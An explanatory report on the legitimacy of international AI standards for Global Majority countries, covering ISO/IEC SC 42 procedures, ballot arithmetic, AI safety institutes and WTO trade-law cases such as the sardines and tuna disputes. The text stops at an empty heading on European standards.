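# The legitimacy of international AI standards and the participation of Global Majority countries

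## Standards, standards bodies and the meaning of legitimacy

International AI standards are documents in which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how to describe, manage, measure or test artificial intelligence systems. Most are voluntary, but governments write them into laws, companies write them into contracts and auditors check firms against them. A standard can therefore affect countries whose experts had little part in drafting it. The debate over the legitimacy of AI standards is about whether such countries have good reason to follow them. Much of this debate concerns the Global Majority, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have had little economic and political influence.

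Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four consolidated AI bills their second reading in December 2024. One provides for risk assessment and mitigation but, unlike the European Union's AI Act, does not sort risks into levels. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, judge that the bill also lacks the technical specifications it would need. If it becomes law, a regulator may have to tell companies what an adequate risk assessment contains, and Nigeria has no AI safety institute (a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI) to advise it. The regulator could adopt ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk. This would save years of drafting, and foreign suppliers may already know the standard. But the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage and the erosion of African knowledge and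 cultural identity among the main risks of AI, and the regulator would have to find out whether a standard written largely elsewhere deals with either.

Many other regulators are in this position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including Nigeria and Kenya. Each has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions identified in the study are in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. That leaves a lot of room for voluntary documents, including standards.

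### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. It is not binding unless a law or contract makes it so. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) quotes ISO's looser description, "a formula that describes the best way of doing something", and adopts Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann's classification of AI standards into five kinds by purpose.

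| Kind | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational and terminology | What the words mean | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), on AI concepts and terminology |
| Process and management | How an organisation should run its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on management systems for AI |
| Measurement | How to put a number on some property | ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), on assessing the performance of machine-learning classifiers |
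| Product testing and performance | Which tests a product has to pass | A Chinese draft standard with tests that a generative AI model must pass before registration |
| Interface and networking | How systems connect | A common message format through which one company's AI agent could call another company's software |

The risk guidance on the Nigerian regulator's desk is a process standard. It describes steps an organisation should take but leaves most judgement about acceptable risk to whoever applies it.

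Fort merges measurement with product testing, on the ground that the two largely overlap where the safety of advanced models is concerned. For questions of legitimacy it seems better to keep them apart. A measurement standard says how to count a model's dangerous answers, and experts can mostly argue about that on technical grounds. A testing standard may also say how many dangerous answers are too many. That is a decision about how much risk to accept, and two countries with equally good engineers could reasonably decide it differently. (Fort makes a related point, that safety thresholds suit groups of countries with similar values and a similar appetite for risk.)

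The five kinds of standard have developed at different rates. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology, had recently turned to process and management, and had produced much less of the other kinds. At that time, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considered testing practices and incident response plans ready for standardisation, but wanted more foundational research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Fort's example of an interface standard, shared methods for interpretability, may therefore be premature.

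### The bodies that write them

ISO is a private, non-governmental organisation whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. But several of the members that vote in ISO are state bodies, including the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) and the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS).

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is also private. It covers electrical and electronic technology, and its members are national committees. ISO and IEC run a joint technical committee for information technology, and in 2017 they created a subcommittee of it for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each national body that takes part in SC 42 has one vote. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Fort counted 31 published AI standards from SC 42 in August 2024. ISO now credits the subcommittee with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development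 goals, so the total is at least 59. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards as a source of income.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is an intergovernmental agency of the United Nations. Its members are states, but companies and universities can join its technical work. Fort reports criticism that the ITU's procedures are too loose to keep out weak or politically motivated proposals, and adds that some major US companies have left.

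The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a private professional association. Its members are individual engineers, not countries, though companies can join its standards arm. Fort doubts that the IEEE is truly international, since a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States.

SC 42 has formal liaisons with both the ITU and IEEE. Of the four bodies, Fort considers ISO and IEC, as a pair, the most promising for AI. This is slightly surprising if one expects governments to give a standard more legitimacy than private organisations do. The ITU gives every member government a seat but, according to Fort, has had trouble keeping important participants.

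### AI safety institutes and their network

Fort describes AI safety institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". They matter for standards because a national standards body covers many fields, which may include lifts and food packaging as well as neural networks, and depends on outside experts, often from industry, for its positions on AI. An institute can give it advice from people who test AI models themselves and work for the public.

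Official names vary, and several have changed. In 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026, the American institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" more generally, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

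| Jurisdiction | Institute or equivalent, late 2026 | In the international network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act | Yes |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Yes |
| Germany | German AI Safety and Security Institute | No |
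| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | No |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Kenya | Few public details of an institute | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Yes |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Yes |

The newest institute is Germany's, which the country's National Security Council decided on in June 2026 and the government announced on 31 August. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, it starts as a virtual body that borrows capacity from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator, and it will have no regulatory powers. This suggests that a country can begin this kind of work without a new building or agency, though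 Germany had two well-staffed authorities to borrow from. In China, Fort found no formal institute in 2024, but did find organisations with some of the same functions, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government announced the change, along with Britain's new role as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network included Germany and Italy but not Kenya. By July 2026, Kenya was a member, the only one from Africa, and Germany and Italy were not. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members as Australia,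 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

NAAIMES does work that comes close to standard-setting, although it is not a standards body. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. In the mission statement that the Canadian government published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members hoped to share the benefits of AI "amongst countries at all stages of development". On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris, which the Dutch government published. The signatories want common technical standards for evaluating the most advanced models and see a role for NAAIMES in making evaluation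 methods accessible to countries in different regions. Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed, although neither belongs to NAAIMES.

### Who counts as the Global Majority

Okolo and Raji use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and where communities have "been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". Under this definition, a country does not qualify by location alone. Japan, for example, is in Asia, but few people would call it economically marginalised.

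Whether China belongs to the Global Majority is disputed, and Okolo and Raji's own usage varies. They treat China as a notable exception to the Western concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and group its technology companies with American ones as dominant actors. Elsewhere they write of Global Majority countries "aside from China" that are building up AI capabilities, which reads as if China belonged to the group but no longer shared its circumstances. Fort says that a forum of the United States and China would mostly exclude the Global Majority, which makes most sense if China is not part of it.

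The Gulf states raise a different problem. Fort names Saudi Arabia, together with Brazil and India, as a Global Majority country active in SC 42. Saudi Arabia meets the geographical part of Okolo and Raji's definition, but it is hard to see how such a rich state meets the economic part, unless past marginalisation is enough. China and Saudi Arabia are both full members of SC 42, so any count of Global Majority participation depends on whether they are included.

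The Global Majority is also distinct from the group of countries without an AI safety institute, though the two overlap. India, for example, is a Global Majority country with an institute, while Norway, which signed the Paris declaration, has no institute and is not part of the Global Majority.

### What "legitimate" means

A standard has normative legitimacy if it has a justified claim to be followed, and perceived legitimacy if the people it affects believe it has such a claim. A survey of Nigerian companies could establish perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, since the companies might trust a bad standard or distrust a good one.

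Writers on AI standards often conflate the two. Fort, for instance, says that standards must be trusted, infers that a broad range of stakeholders must be involved, and adds that all the relevant countries need to endorse the standards. Trust is a belief, involvement is a fact about procedure, and endorsement is a political act. The three may well occur together, but showing that they do requires evidence, which is difficult to look for if the definition already combines them.

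Legitimacy can also be divided by its source. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the results serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open, fair and accountable the process in between is. For an AI standard, input includes who proposed, drafted and voted on it. Throughput includes access to the drafts and whether the committee answered the comments it received. Output is whether the standard does its job, for example whether a safety test catches unsafe systems. Each of the three can be a reason why a standard deserves to be followed, and each can also lead people to believe that it does, so all three apply to both sides of the first division.

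An invented example shows how a standard can have one kind of legitimacy without another. Suppose SC 42 publishes a test of whether chatbots refuse to help with fraud. Every national body received the drafts on time and the committee answered each comment, so the standard has throughput legitimacy. Nobody from West Africa took part, so it lacks input legitimacy there. The drafters tried the test in English, Mandarin and Japanese, and it works well in London. In the Nigerian city of Kano, where many users write in Hausa, a chatbot that passed the test still helps fraudsters. The standard's output legitimacy is therefore high in London and low in Kano. Nigerian banks may accept the certificate anyway because they know the ISO name, which would give the standard perceived legitimacy in a place where its normative claim is weak.

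More input would not necessarily have fixed this. The committee could have paid for tests in Hausa without any Nigerian delegates, and a Nigerian delegate with no budget for testing might have voted for the draft unchanged. The regulator in Abuja therefore has two questions to answer: whether the standard works in Nigeria, and whether Nigeria should have had a say in it. Local trials can answer the first question, but not the second, or how much having a say should count if the standard works.

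## How ISO and IEC decide on an AI standard

Nigeria formally had the same vote on ISO/IEC 23894 as the United States. ISO and IEC give each country one vote in their joint committees, and a full member can vote on the last two drafts of a standard even if it never joined the committee that wrote them. But the committee has settled most of the text by then, and fewer countries can take part in the earlier decisions.

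SC 42 took a little over four years, from the first committee decision to publication in December 2023, to produce ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Some of the rules for developing standards have changed since. The 2026 edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) came into force as a single rulebook on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) told its members in a circular that this edition replaces the separate ISO and IEC supplements and the one for JTC 1, the joint committee above SC 42. The sequence of stages and the main voting test have not changed, but several time limits have.

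### From proposal to publication

A national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member (P-member) agrees to vote and contribute. An observing member (O-member) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. P-membership is easy to lose. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a P-member that misses a single ballot on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft gets a reminder, and becomes an O-member if it doesn't answer satisfactorily within four weeks. It can become a P-member again after a year.

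| Stage | Who writes | Who comments | Who votes | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer, often a national body | P-members | P-members | Project dates from 26 August 2020 |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | The same experts | Nobody | From October 2020 |
| Committee draft | Working group and secretariat | P-members, O-members, liaison organisations | Normally nobody | Before November 2022 |
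| Enquiry draft | Working group and secretariat | All national bodies, liaison organisations | All national bodies | From 9 November 2022 |
| Final draft | Secretariat and editors | All national bodies, but only for the next revision | All national bodies | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
| Review | Working group or secretariat, as a recommendation | All national bodies | P-members | Probably by the end of 2028 |

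More countries can act as a draft moves down this table, but there is less and less they can change.

Work on 42001 began in October 2019 in Tokyo, where SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard for AI, and in April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, an extra step for standards of this type (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), an entry in a British database of AI standards, dates the project's pre-draft stage to 26 August 2020. In October 2020, SC 42 approved the project plan and gave the work to its Working Group 1.

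A new project now needs the support of at least two-thirds of the P-members voting. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also promise to provide experts. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written reason. O-members receive the proposal for information only.

The pledge of experts is probably the harder condition for a poorer country to meet. Suppose Kenya proposed a standard for testing chatbots in African languages, and 25 of 30 voting members supported it. If only Kenya and three others offered experts, the committee could hold a four-week ballot to find a fifth country. If none came forward, the project would normally fail, although the technical management board, which oversees all the committees, can make an exception when very few members have the expertise. By contrast, five well-staffed countries can start almost any project that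 the rest do not actively oppose.

Proposing a standard also brings some control over it. The proposer nominates the project leader and must make every effort to supply a first working draft. India took this route early, proposing a standard on managing big-data analytics in 2018. An Indian expert, Gautam Banerjee, became editor of the resulting project, ISO/IEC 24668.

Working Group 1 had about two years to turn its plan for 42001 into an enquiry draft. Some of the text already existed, because ISO's management-system standards share their clause titles, core definitions and much of their wording so that a company can run its quality, security and AI systems together. In the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the ten main clauses fill about 16 pages. The annexes, which include the AI-specific controls and guidance on using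 them, fill about twice as many. An expert who wanted to change how 42001 deals with AI had the most room to do so in the annexes.

When a working group has a text it can agree on, the secretariat sends it as a committee draft to P-members and O-members, who have at least eight weeks to comment. This is the main opportunity for countries to comment on the substance. The committee has to respond to every comment, so even a small national body that sends in a single page will at least get an answer. Responding to everyone is a lot of work, and in October 2022 SC 42 set up a group just to consider the logistics of resolving comments. The chair can skip this stage if the working group has already reached consensus, in which case countries without an expert in the group may first see the text as an enquiry draft.

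The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. In most countries a mirror committee, a national group of experts, decides how to vote and what comments to submit. Britain's is called ART/1. BSI published the national version of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022), on 14 November 2022, and anyone with a free account could comment on it for seven weeks, until 2 January. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the experts had drafted the text before most of the standard's future users had tried a chatbot of this kind.

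After the enquiry, the working group reviews the comments and can still make technical changes. If it makes none and the draft has passed, the standard goes straight to publication. Otherwise, national bodies usually vote on a final draft, which they can accept or reject but no longer amend. That ballot lasted eight weeks for 42001 and would now last six. ISO and IEC published 42001 on 18 December 2023, 17 days after voting closed.

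A common estimate is that an ISO standard takes three years. ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months from its August 2020 date, nearly four months longer than planned. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), lists a due date of 26 August 2023. SC 42's standard on the governance implications of AI, ISO/IEC 38507, was also late. In April 2019 the committee planned to publish it in November 2021, but it came out in 2022.

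Voting and formal comment periods take up only 38 weeks of the time needed to develop a standard under the current defaults (12 weeks for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final draft). Most of the remaining time is spent writing and dealing with comments, so a country that only votes is absent for most of the process.

The current rules are stricter about delay. A project has to reach the approval stage within 36 months or ISO and IEC cancel it automatically, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 might have needed that extension, since its final ballot opened more than 37 months after the project started. The limit should help standards keep up with AI, but it also pressures committees to stop discussing objections, including those from countries that joined late.

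A standard can still change after publication. From May 2027, each standard will have a "stability date", by which its committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. For a first edition, that date can be at most five years away, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years. ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition (ISO, 2023). If the five years run from publication, its review is due by the end of 2028, and a country that missed the drafting could ask for changes then or earlier. Twelve years is a long time for an AI standard to go without a compulsory review, though committees can choose shorter periods and start a revision at any time.

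### A worked ballot

An enquiry draft or a final draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and other national bodies together, are negative.

Abstentions do not count towards either condition. Nor do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose SC 42 has 39 P-members, of which 32 vote for or against a final draft. Four other national bodies also vote, so there are 36 votes in total. The draft needs the support of two-thirds of the 32 voting P-members, so at least 22 must vote in favour. It also fails if more than a quarter of all 36 votes are negative, so ten or more negative votes block it.

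In this ballot, votes in favour from 22 of the 32 P-members are necessary but not enough. The other ten would be against, and ten negative votes are too many even if all four outsiders vote yes, so the draft needs at least 23 P-members in favour. The table below shows this case and some variations.

| P-members for / against | Others for / against | P-members in favour | Negative votes, of all cast | Result |
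|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 / 9 | 4 / 0 | 71.9% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 22 / 10 | 4 / 0 | 68.8% | 27.8% | Fails |
| 26 / 6 | 0 / 4 | 81.3% | 27.8% | Fails |
| 21 / 11 | 12 / 0 | 65.6% | 25.0% | Fails |
| 22 / 6, after four opponents abstain | 4 / 0 | 78.6% | 18.8% | Passes |
| 32 / 0 | 0 / 11 | 100% | 25.6% | Fails |

With 32 P-members voting, the two-thirds rule makes a difference only if at least a dozen other countries vote in favour, as in the fourth row. It then stops countries outside the work from pushing through a text that over a third of the voting P-members reject. In smaller ballots, the limit on negative votes does all the work. (Microsoft's OOXML document format failed both conditions in 2007 and met them in 2008.)

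The last row seems the most important for the Global Majority. Eleven national bodies from outside SC 42 could stop a standard that all 32 voting P-members support. Africa alone has more than eleven full members of ISO. Countries outside SC 42 therefore have some formal power over its standards, although they would have to organise to use it.

A national body that votes against a draft must include technical comments, so it could not just object that nobody had consulted West Africa. It would have to write something like "the test set contains no Hausa, so the pass mark does not apply to Hausa speakers", which requires someone who has studied the test. If the committee's leaders and the national body disagree about whether a comment is technical, the technical management board gets involved.

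A committee that loses the vote can still publish the text as a Technical Specification, a lower-ranking document that needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting. The eleven outsiders would have blocked an International Standard, but the committee could still have published the text under the ISO and IEC names.

ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain if they have no national consensus or no expert input on a draft. An abstention counts as taking part, so the country keeps its P-membership, but abstentions are left out when the votes are tallied. The draft in the fifth row of the table has no more support than the one that fails in the second row, but it passes because four opponents abstained. A committee's membership list can therefore include countries that have never affected a ballot, which is a reason not to treat the length of the list as a measure of input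 legitimacy.

### Consensus and the experts who draft

Before the ballots, committees are supposed to work by consensus. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a committee has consensus if its members broadly agree and no important group with a stake in the text keeps up "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance. It does not require unanimity, but the process has to take everyone's views into account and try to reconcile them.

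Opposition counts as sustained only if someone expresses it at a meeting with minutes and an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. A lot therefore depends on who counts as important, which the committee's leaders decide case by case. If they find sustained opposition, they have to try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the objection and carry on. If they are unsure whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough. Opponents can appeal.

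The need to raise opposition in a meeting seems to put countries with few experts at a disadvantage. A written comment gets a reply, but an objection can delay the text only if someone attends and keeps raising it. However, a stricter definition of consensus would let any single member block a standard, and it is hard to see how SC 42 would have finished 42001 under such a rule.

Experts write the text in working groups, where "one country, one vote" does not apply. P-members nominate these experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. If KEBS nominates an engineer from a Nairobi bank, she argues for what she thinks is right, and KEBS can still vote against the result. This lets experts change their minds without asking their governments, and an expert from a small country can persuade the group with a good argument.

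The number of experts each country sends also matters. A committee may limit how many each member appoints, but it doesn't have to. Without a limit, a country could send a dozen people to a group where Kenya has one, enough to cover every subgroup and late-night call. Many experts work for companies with an interest in the outcome. They still have that interest when they speak in a personal capacity, and speaking that way makes it harder to hold the country that nominated them responsible for what they say.

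O-members cannot appoint experts to a working group. Some international organisations can, through a category A liaison, which also lets them comment and propose new work but not vote. ISO lists 26 such organisations for SC 42, including UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. At least eight are European and none is African. A European trade unionist can therefore help draft an AI standard, while an expert from an observing country has to wait for the committee draft unless the group's leader invites her as a guest for up to two meetings.

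### What secretariats, convenors and editors control

One national body provides each committee's secretariat, as the American National Standards Institute does for SC 42. The secretariat has to act in a purely international capacity, without favouring its own country, and the chair cannot vote or serve as a national delegate. Their formal powers are nonetheless considerable:

- The secretariat sets the agenda for meetings, helps to set priorities and target dates, and can propose cancelling a project that is late or has little support.
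- It prepares committee drafts and enquiry drafts, and arranges for the treatment of comments.
- It nominates the subcommittee's chair, whom two-thirds of the voting P-members of the parent committee then have to approve.
- After a committee draft, it proposes whether to discuss the comments at a meeting, send out a new version or go on to the enquiry.

If two P-members object within eight weeks to circulating a new version of the draft or to moving it to the next stage, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. Two P-members can also force a meeting if they disagree with the chair's decision after the enquiry vote. Two small countries that read the documents carefully can therefore delay a standard, even if no other member agrees with them.

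A convenor leads a working group and also has to put national interests aside. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Convenors arrange the group's meetings, invite guests, report inactive experts (whom ISO or IEC may then remove) and can suggest skipping the committee draft. Working groups don't settle disputes by vote, so the convenor has a good deal of influence over when a discussion is finished. The new rules require an open call for candidates, lasting at least six weeks, before every appointment or reappointment. This gives other countries a regular chance to compete, but only if they have someone with the time to do the job.

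The editor has the least formal authority of the three. A project editor updates the text and must follow the working group's instructions. SC 42 has appointed editors for years, but under the 2026 rules the role is optional, and the project leader does the editing if nobody else does. An editor isn't allowed to insert a requirement the group has rejected. Still, groups often agree on the substance of a change and leave the wording to someone, and changing "should" to "shall" in a standard turns advice into a requirement. Other experts can catch a slanted sentence if they read the next draft closely.

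The rules let office-holders influence a standard's timing and wording but not the final vote, and a secretariat that ignored too many members would risk losing the ballot. This influence does not show that office-holders abuse their positions. Cost is a more ordinary problem, because ISO and IEC award a secretariat only to a national body that can show it has the resources. The countries most likely to get this influence are therefore those that already have money and staff.

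### Full members, other members and the ISO Council

Equal voting applies only to full members of ISO. There are two other classes:

| Class | Vote on standards | Part in technical work | Adopt and sell ISO standards at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correspondent member | No | As an observer | Yes |
| Subscriber member | No | No, but receives information | No |

The national standards bodies of Nigeria, Kenya and India are full members of ISO. Correspondent members usually come from countries whose national standards work is not yet fully developed, and subscriber members usually come from very small economies. Both pay lower fees than full members. A correspondent member can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard even though it had no vote on it. This is perhaps the clearest case of a country following a standard without formal input.

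Full members also have unequal influence over how ISO is run. Twenty national bodies have seats on the ISO Council, which governs the organisation between its general assemblies. ISO ranks its full members by how much they pay in fees, how many secretariats they run and how many committees they take part in, then divides them into groups with a set number of seats each. The small top group, which includes the American, German and Chinese bodies, has effectively permanent seats, and members in the lower groups compete for the rest.

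The ranking counts what poorer countries find hardest to afford. One can defend it on the grounds that the members who do and pay the most should have the most say in how ISO spends its money, and the groups do reserve some seats for smaller contributors. The Council doesn't vote on individual AI standards, so it influences a text like ISO/IEC 42001 indirectly, mostly through the technical management board. The board works under the Council, hears appeals and chooses between national bodies that want the same secretariat.

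## How law, trade rules and certification give a standard authority

When a government writes a voluntary standard into legislation, it becomes what trade lawyers call a technical regulation, according to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*. Governments have reasons to do this that have little to do with the standard's quality. For example, trade rules give them some protection against complaints from other countries if they copy an international standard. The EU offers similar protection to companies that follow certain European standards. Even where no law mentions a standard, customers can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate.

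### The duty to use international standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), an annex to the agreement that established the World Trade Organization (WTO), binds all WTO members, including Nigeria, Kenya and India. It exists to stop governments from using product rules to shelter local firms.

Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations, including standards whose completion is imminent. A government can depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve its legitimate objectives, for instance because of the country's climate or geography. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in the Agreement, such as health, safety or preventing deception, is presumed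 not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that claims otherwise must rebut this presumption.

Suppose Nigeria requires a risk assessment for medical scanners that use AI. Basing the rule on ISO/IEC 23894 makes it harder for a foreign government to challenge as a trade barrier. If Nigeria writes its own rule instead, that government can ask why it ignored the international standard. For a regulator with few trade lawyers, copying the standard is therefore safer, whatever it thinks of the text.

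These rules also seem to have made joining ISO more attractive. The World Bank finds that membership among the standards bodies of low- and middle-income countries rose significantly in 1993, in anticipation of the WTO's creation. Wide participation may therefore result partly from a standard's authority, as well as contributing to it.

### Peru and the sardines

Peru showed that a smaller country can use Article 2.4 against a larger economy. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, had a standard that covered 21 species and allowed those other than *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as "X sardines", where X could be a country, so "Peruvian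 sardines" would have been an acceptable label.

A WTO panel sided with Peru, and the Appellate Body's ruling, *European Communities* (2002), confirmed that the EU had breached Article 2.4. The article applied even though the EU's regulation was older than the WTO. The EU argued that its rule needed only a "rational relationship" to the Codex standard to be based on it, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that a "basis" has to be something like the rule's principal constituent.

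The EU also argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the negotiators had adapted a definition from ISO and IEC and left out its mention of consensus. It added that standards bodies can still choose to require consensus. An AI standard adopted over the objections of a quarter of the voting countries could therefore create a duty under Article 2.4, even for the countries that voted against it.

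The ruling gives those countries some protection too. The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body put the burden on Peru, which had to show that the standard would serve the EU's own aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. Peru succeeded, partly because the panel found no proof that consumers in most member states had always linked the name "sardines" only with the European fish. If Nigeria rejected a safety test for AI toys because it contained no Hausa, the complaining government would likewise have to show that the test would protect Nigerian children. Nigeria would still need its own evidence if that government produced some.

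Such a victory would be harder to enforce now. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the quorum to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration.

### Which bodies count as international

Nobody in the sardines case disputed that Codex was an international standards body. The TBT Agreement does not list such bodies, and in US–Tuna II (2012) the WTO Appellate Body had to decide what makes a body international.

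Mexico wanted to sell tuna in the United States under the "dolphin-safe" label of the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), and argued that the AIDCP's definition was an international standard. The Appellate Body held that such a standard has to come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation, whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A new country could join the AIDCP only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The judges accepted that it would be one if it followed automatically whenever a country expressed interest, but Mexico had not shown this, so the label failed the test. (Mexico won on a separate claim of discrimination.)

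The judges also said that the more countries take part in developing a standard, the more likely the body's work is to count as "recognised". The EU had told them that recognition gives standards "the necessary legitimacy to justify their potentially far-reaching effects". This is probably the clearest support in trade law for the view that broad participation makes a standard more legitimate. But the Appellate Body treated participation as one piece of evidence among several and set no minimum number of countries.

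To interpret "open", the Appellate Body relied on six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade had adopted by consensus in 2000. The panel in the sardines case had called them a mere policy statement, but by 2012 the Appellate Body regarded them as an agreement between WTO members that can guide how the treaty is read. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) examines how far 260 regional trade agreements had taken up the principles, and describes them as arguably the committee's most important decision in over 20 years. The table follows the text reprinted in a compilation of the committee's decisions (WTO, 2017).

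| Principle | What a standards body should do | How it bears on ISO and IEC's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce new work early, share drafts and allow time for written comments | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on an enquiry draft |
| Openness | Admit bodies from all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage | Any country can seek membership, but correspondent and subscriber members cannot vote |
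| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, including in the fees charged for documents | Most of the standards cost money |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to needs in various countries, and prefer performance requirements to design requirements | A chatbot test that covers only a few major languages would fit this badly |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international bodies | SC 42 has liaisons with the ITU and IEEE |
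| Development dimension | Look for practical ways to help developing countries take part, and avoid excluding them in practice | Full members have equal votes, but poorer ones can afford fewer experts |

ISO and IEC should pass the openness test fairly comfortably. A challenge based on ISO's fees would be hard to win, although a critic could argue that they keep small economies in membership classes without a vote, and the Appellate Body also objected to terms of accession that put some countries at a disadvantage in practice. The TBT Agreement itself borrows definitions from an ISO/IEC guide, and if ISO did not count as international, few other bodies would seem to qualify. The test mainly concerns whether countries may join and take part, so an AI standard written by 30 rich countries while everyone else stayed away could have the same force under Article 2.4 as one with contributions from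 every continent.

A network of AI safety institutes that admits countries only by invitation would probably not qualify as an international standards body under WTO rules, however good its guidance, unless the invitations were automatic. In the tuna case, the states originally eligible to join the AIDCP were largely those whose vessels fished in the area, and the United States complained that this left out countries with consumer or conservation interests. The Appellate Body agreed that a standards body must not privilege particular interests. A network that required every member to have a safety institute might face a similar complaint from countries that use AI but do not test it. The network's members could send their texts to ISO for adoption, although the six principles also apply to work that an international body delegates to another organisation.

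### Goods and services

An explanatory note limits the TBT Agreement to goods and their related processes and production methods, whereas the ISO/IEC guide also covers services. An insulin pump controlled by AI is clearly a good, but a chatbot that a bank in Lagos uses over the internet looks more like a service, and a developer may offer the same model both ways. How far the Agreement applies to AI software is therefore disputed. The WTO's agreement on services mentions international standards only as something to take into account when judging certain domestic rules, which is much weaker than a duty to use them.

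ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems, and it is not obvious that a management system counts as a production method for any particular product. The pressure from trade law is therefore strongest for AI inside machines and rather weak for the general-purpose models that safety institutes mostly test.

### European standards and the AI Act

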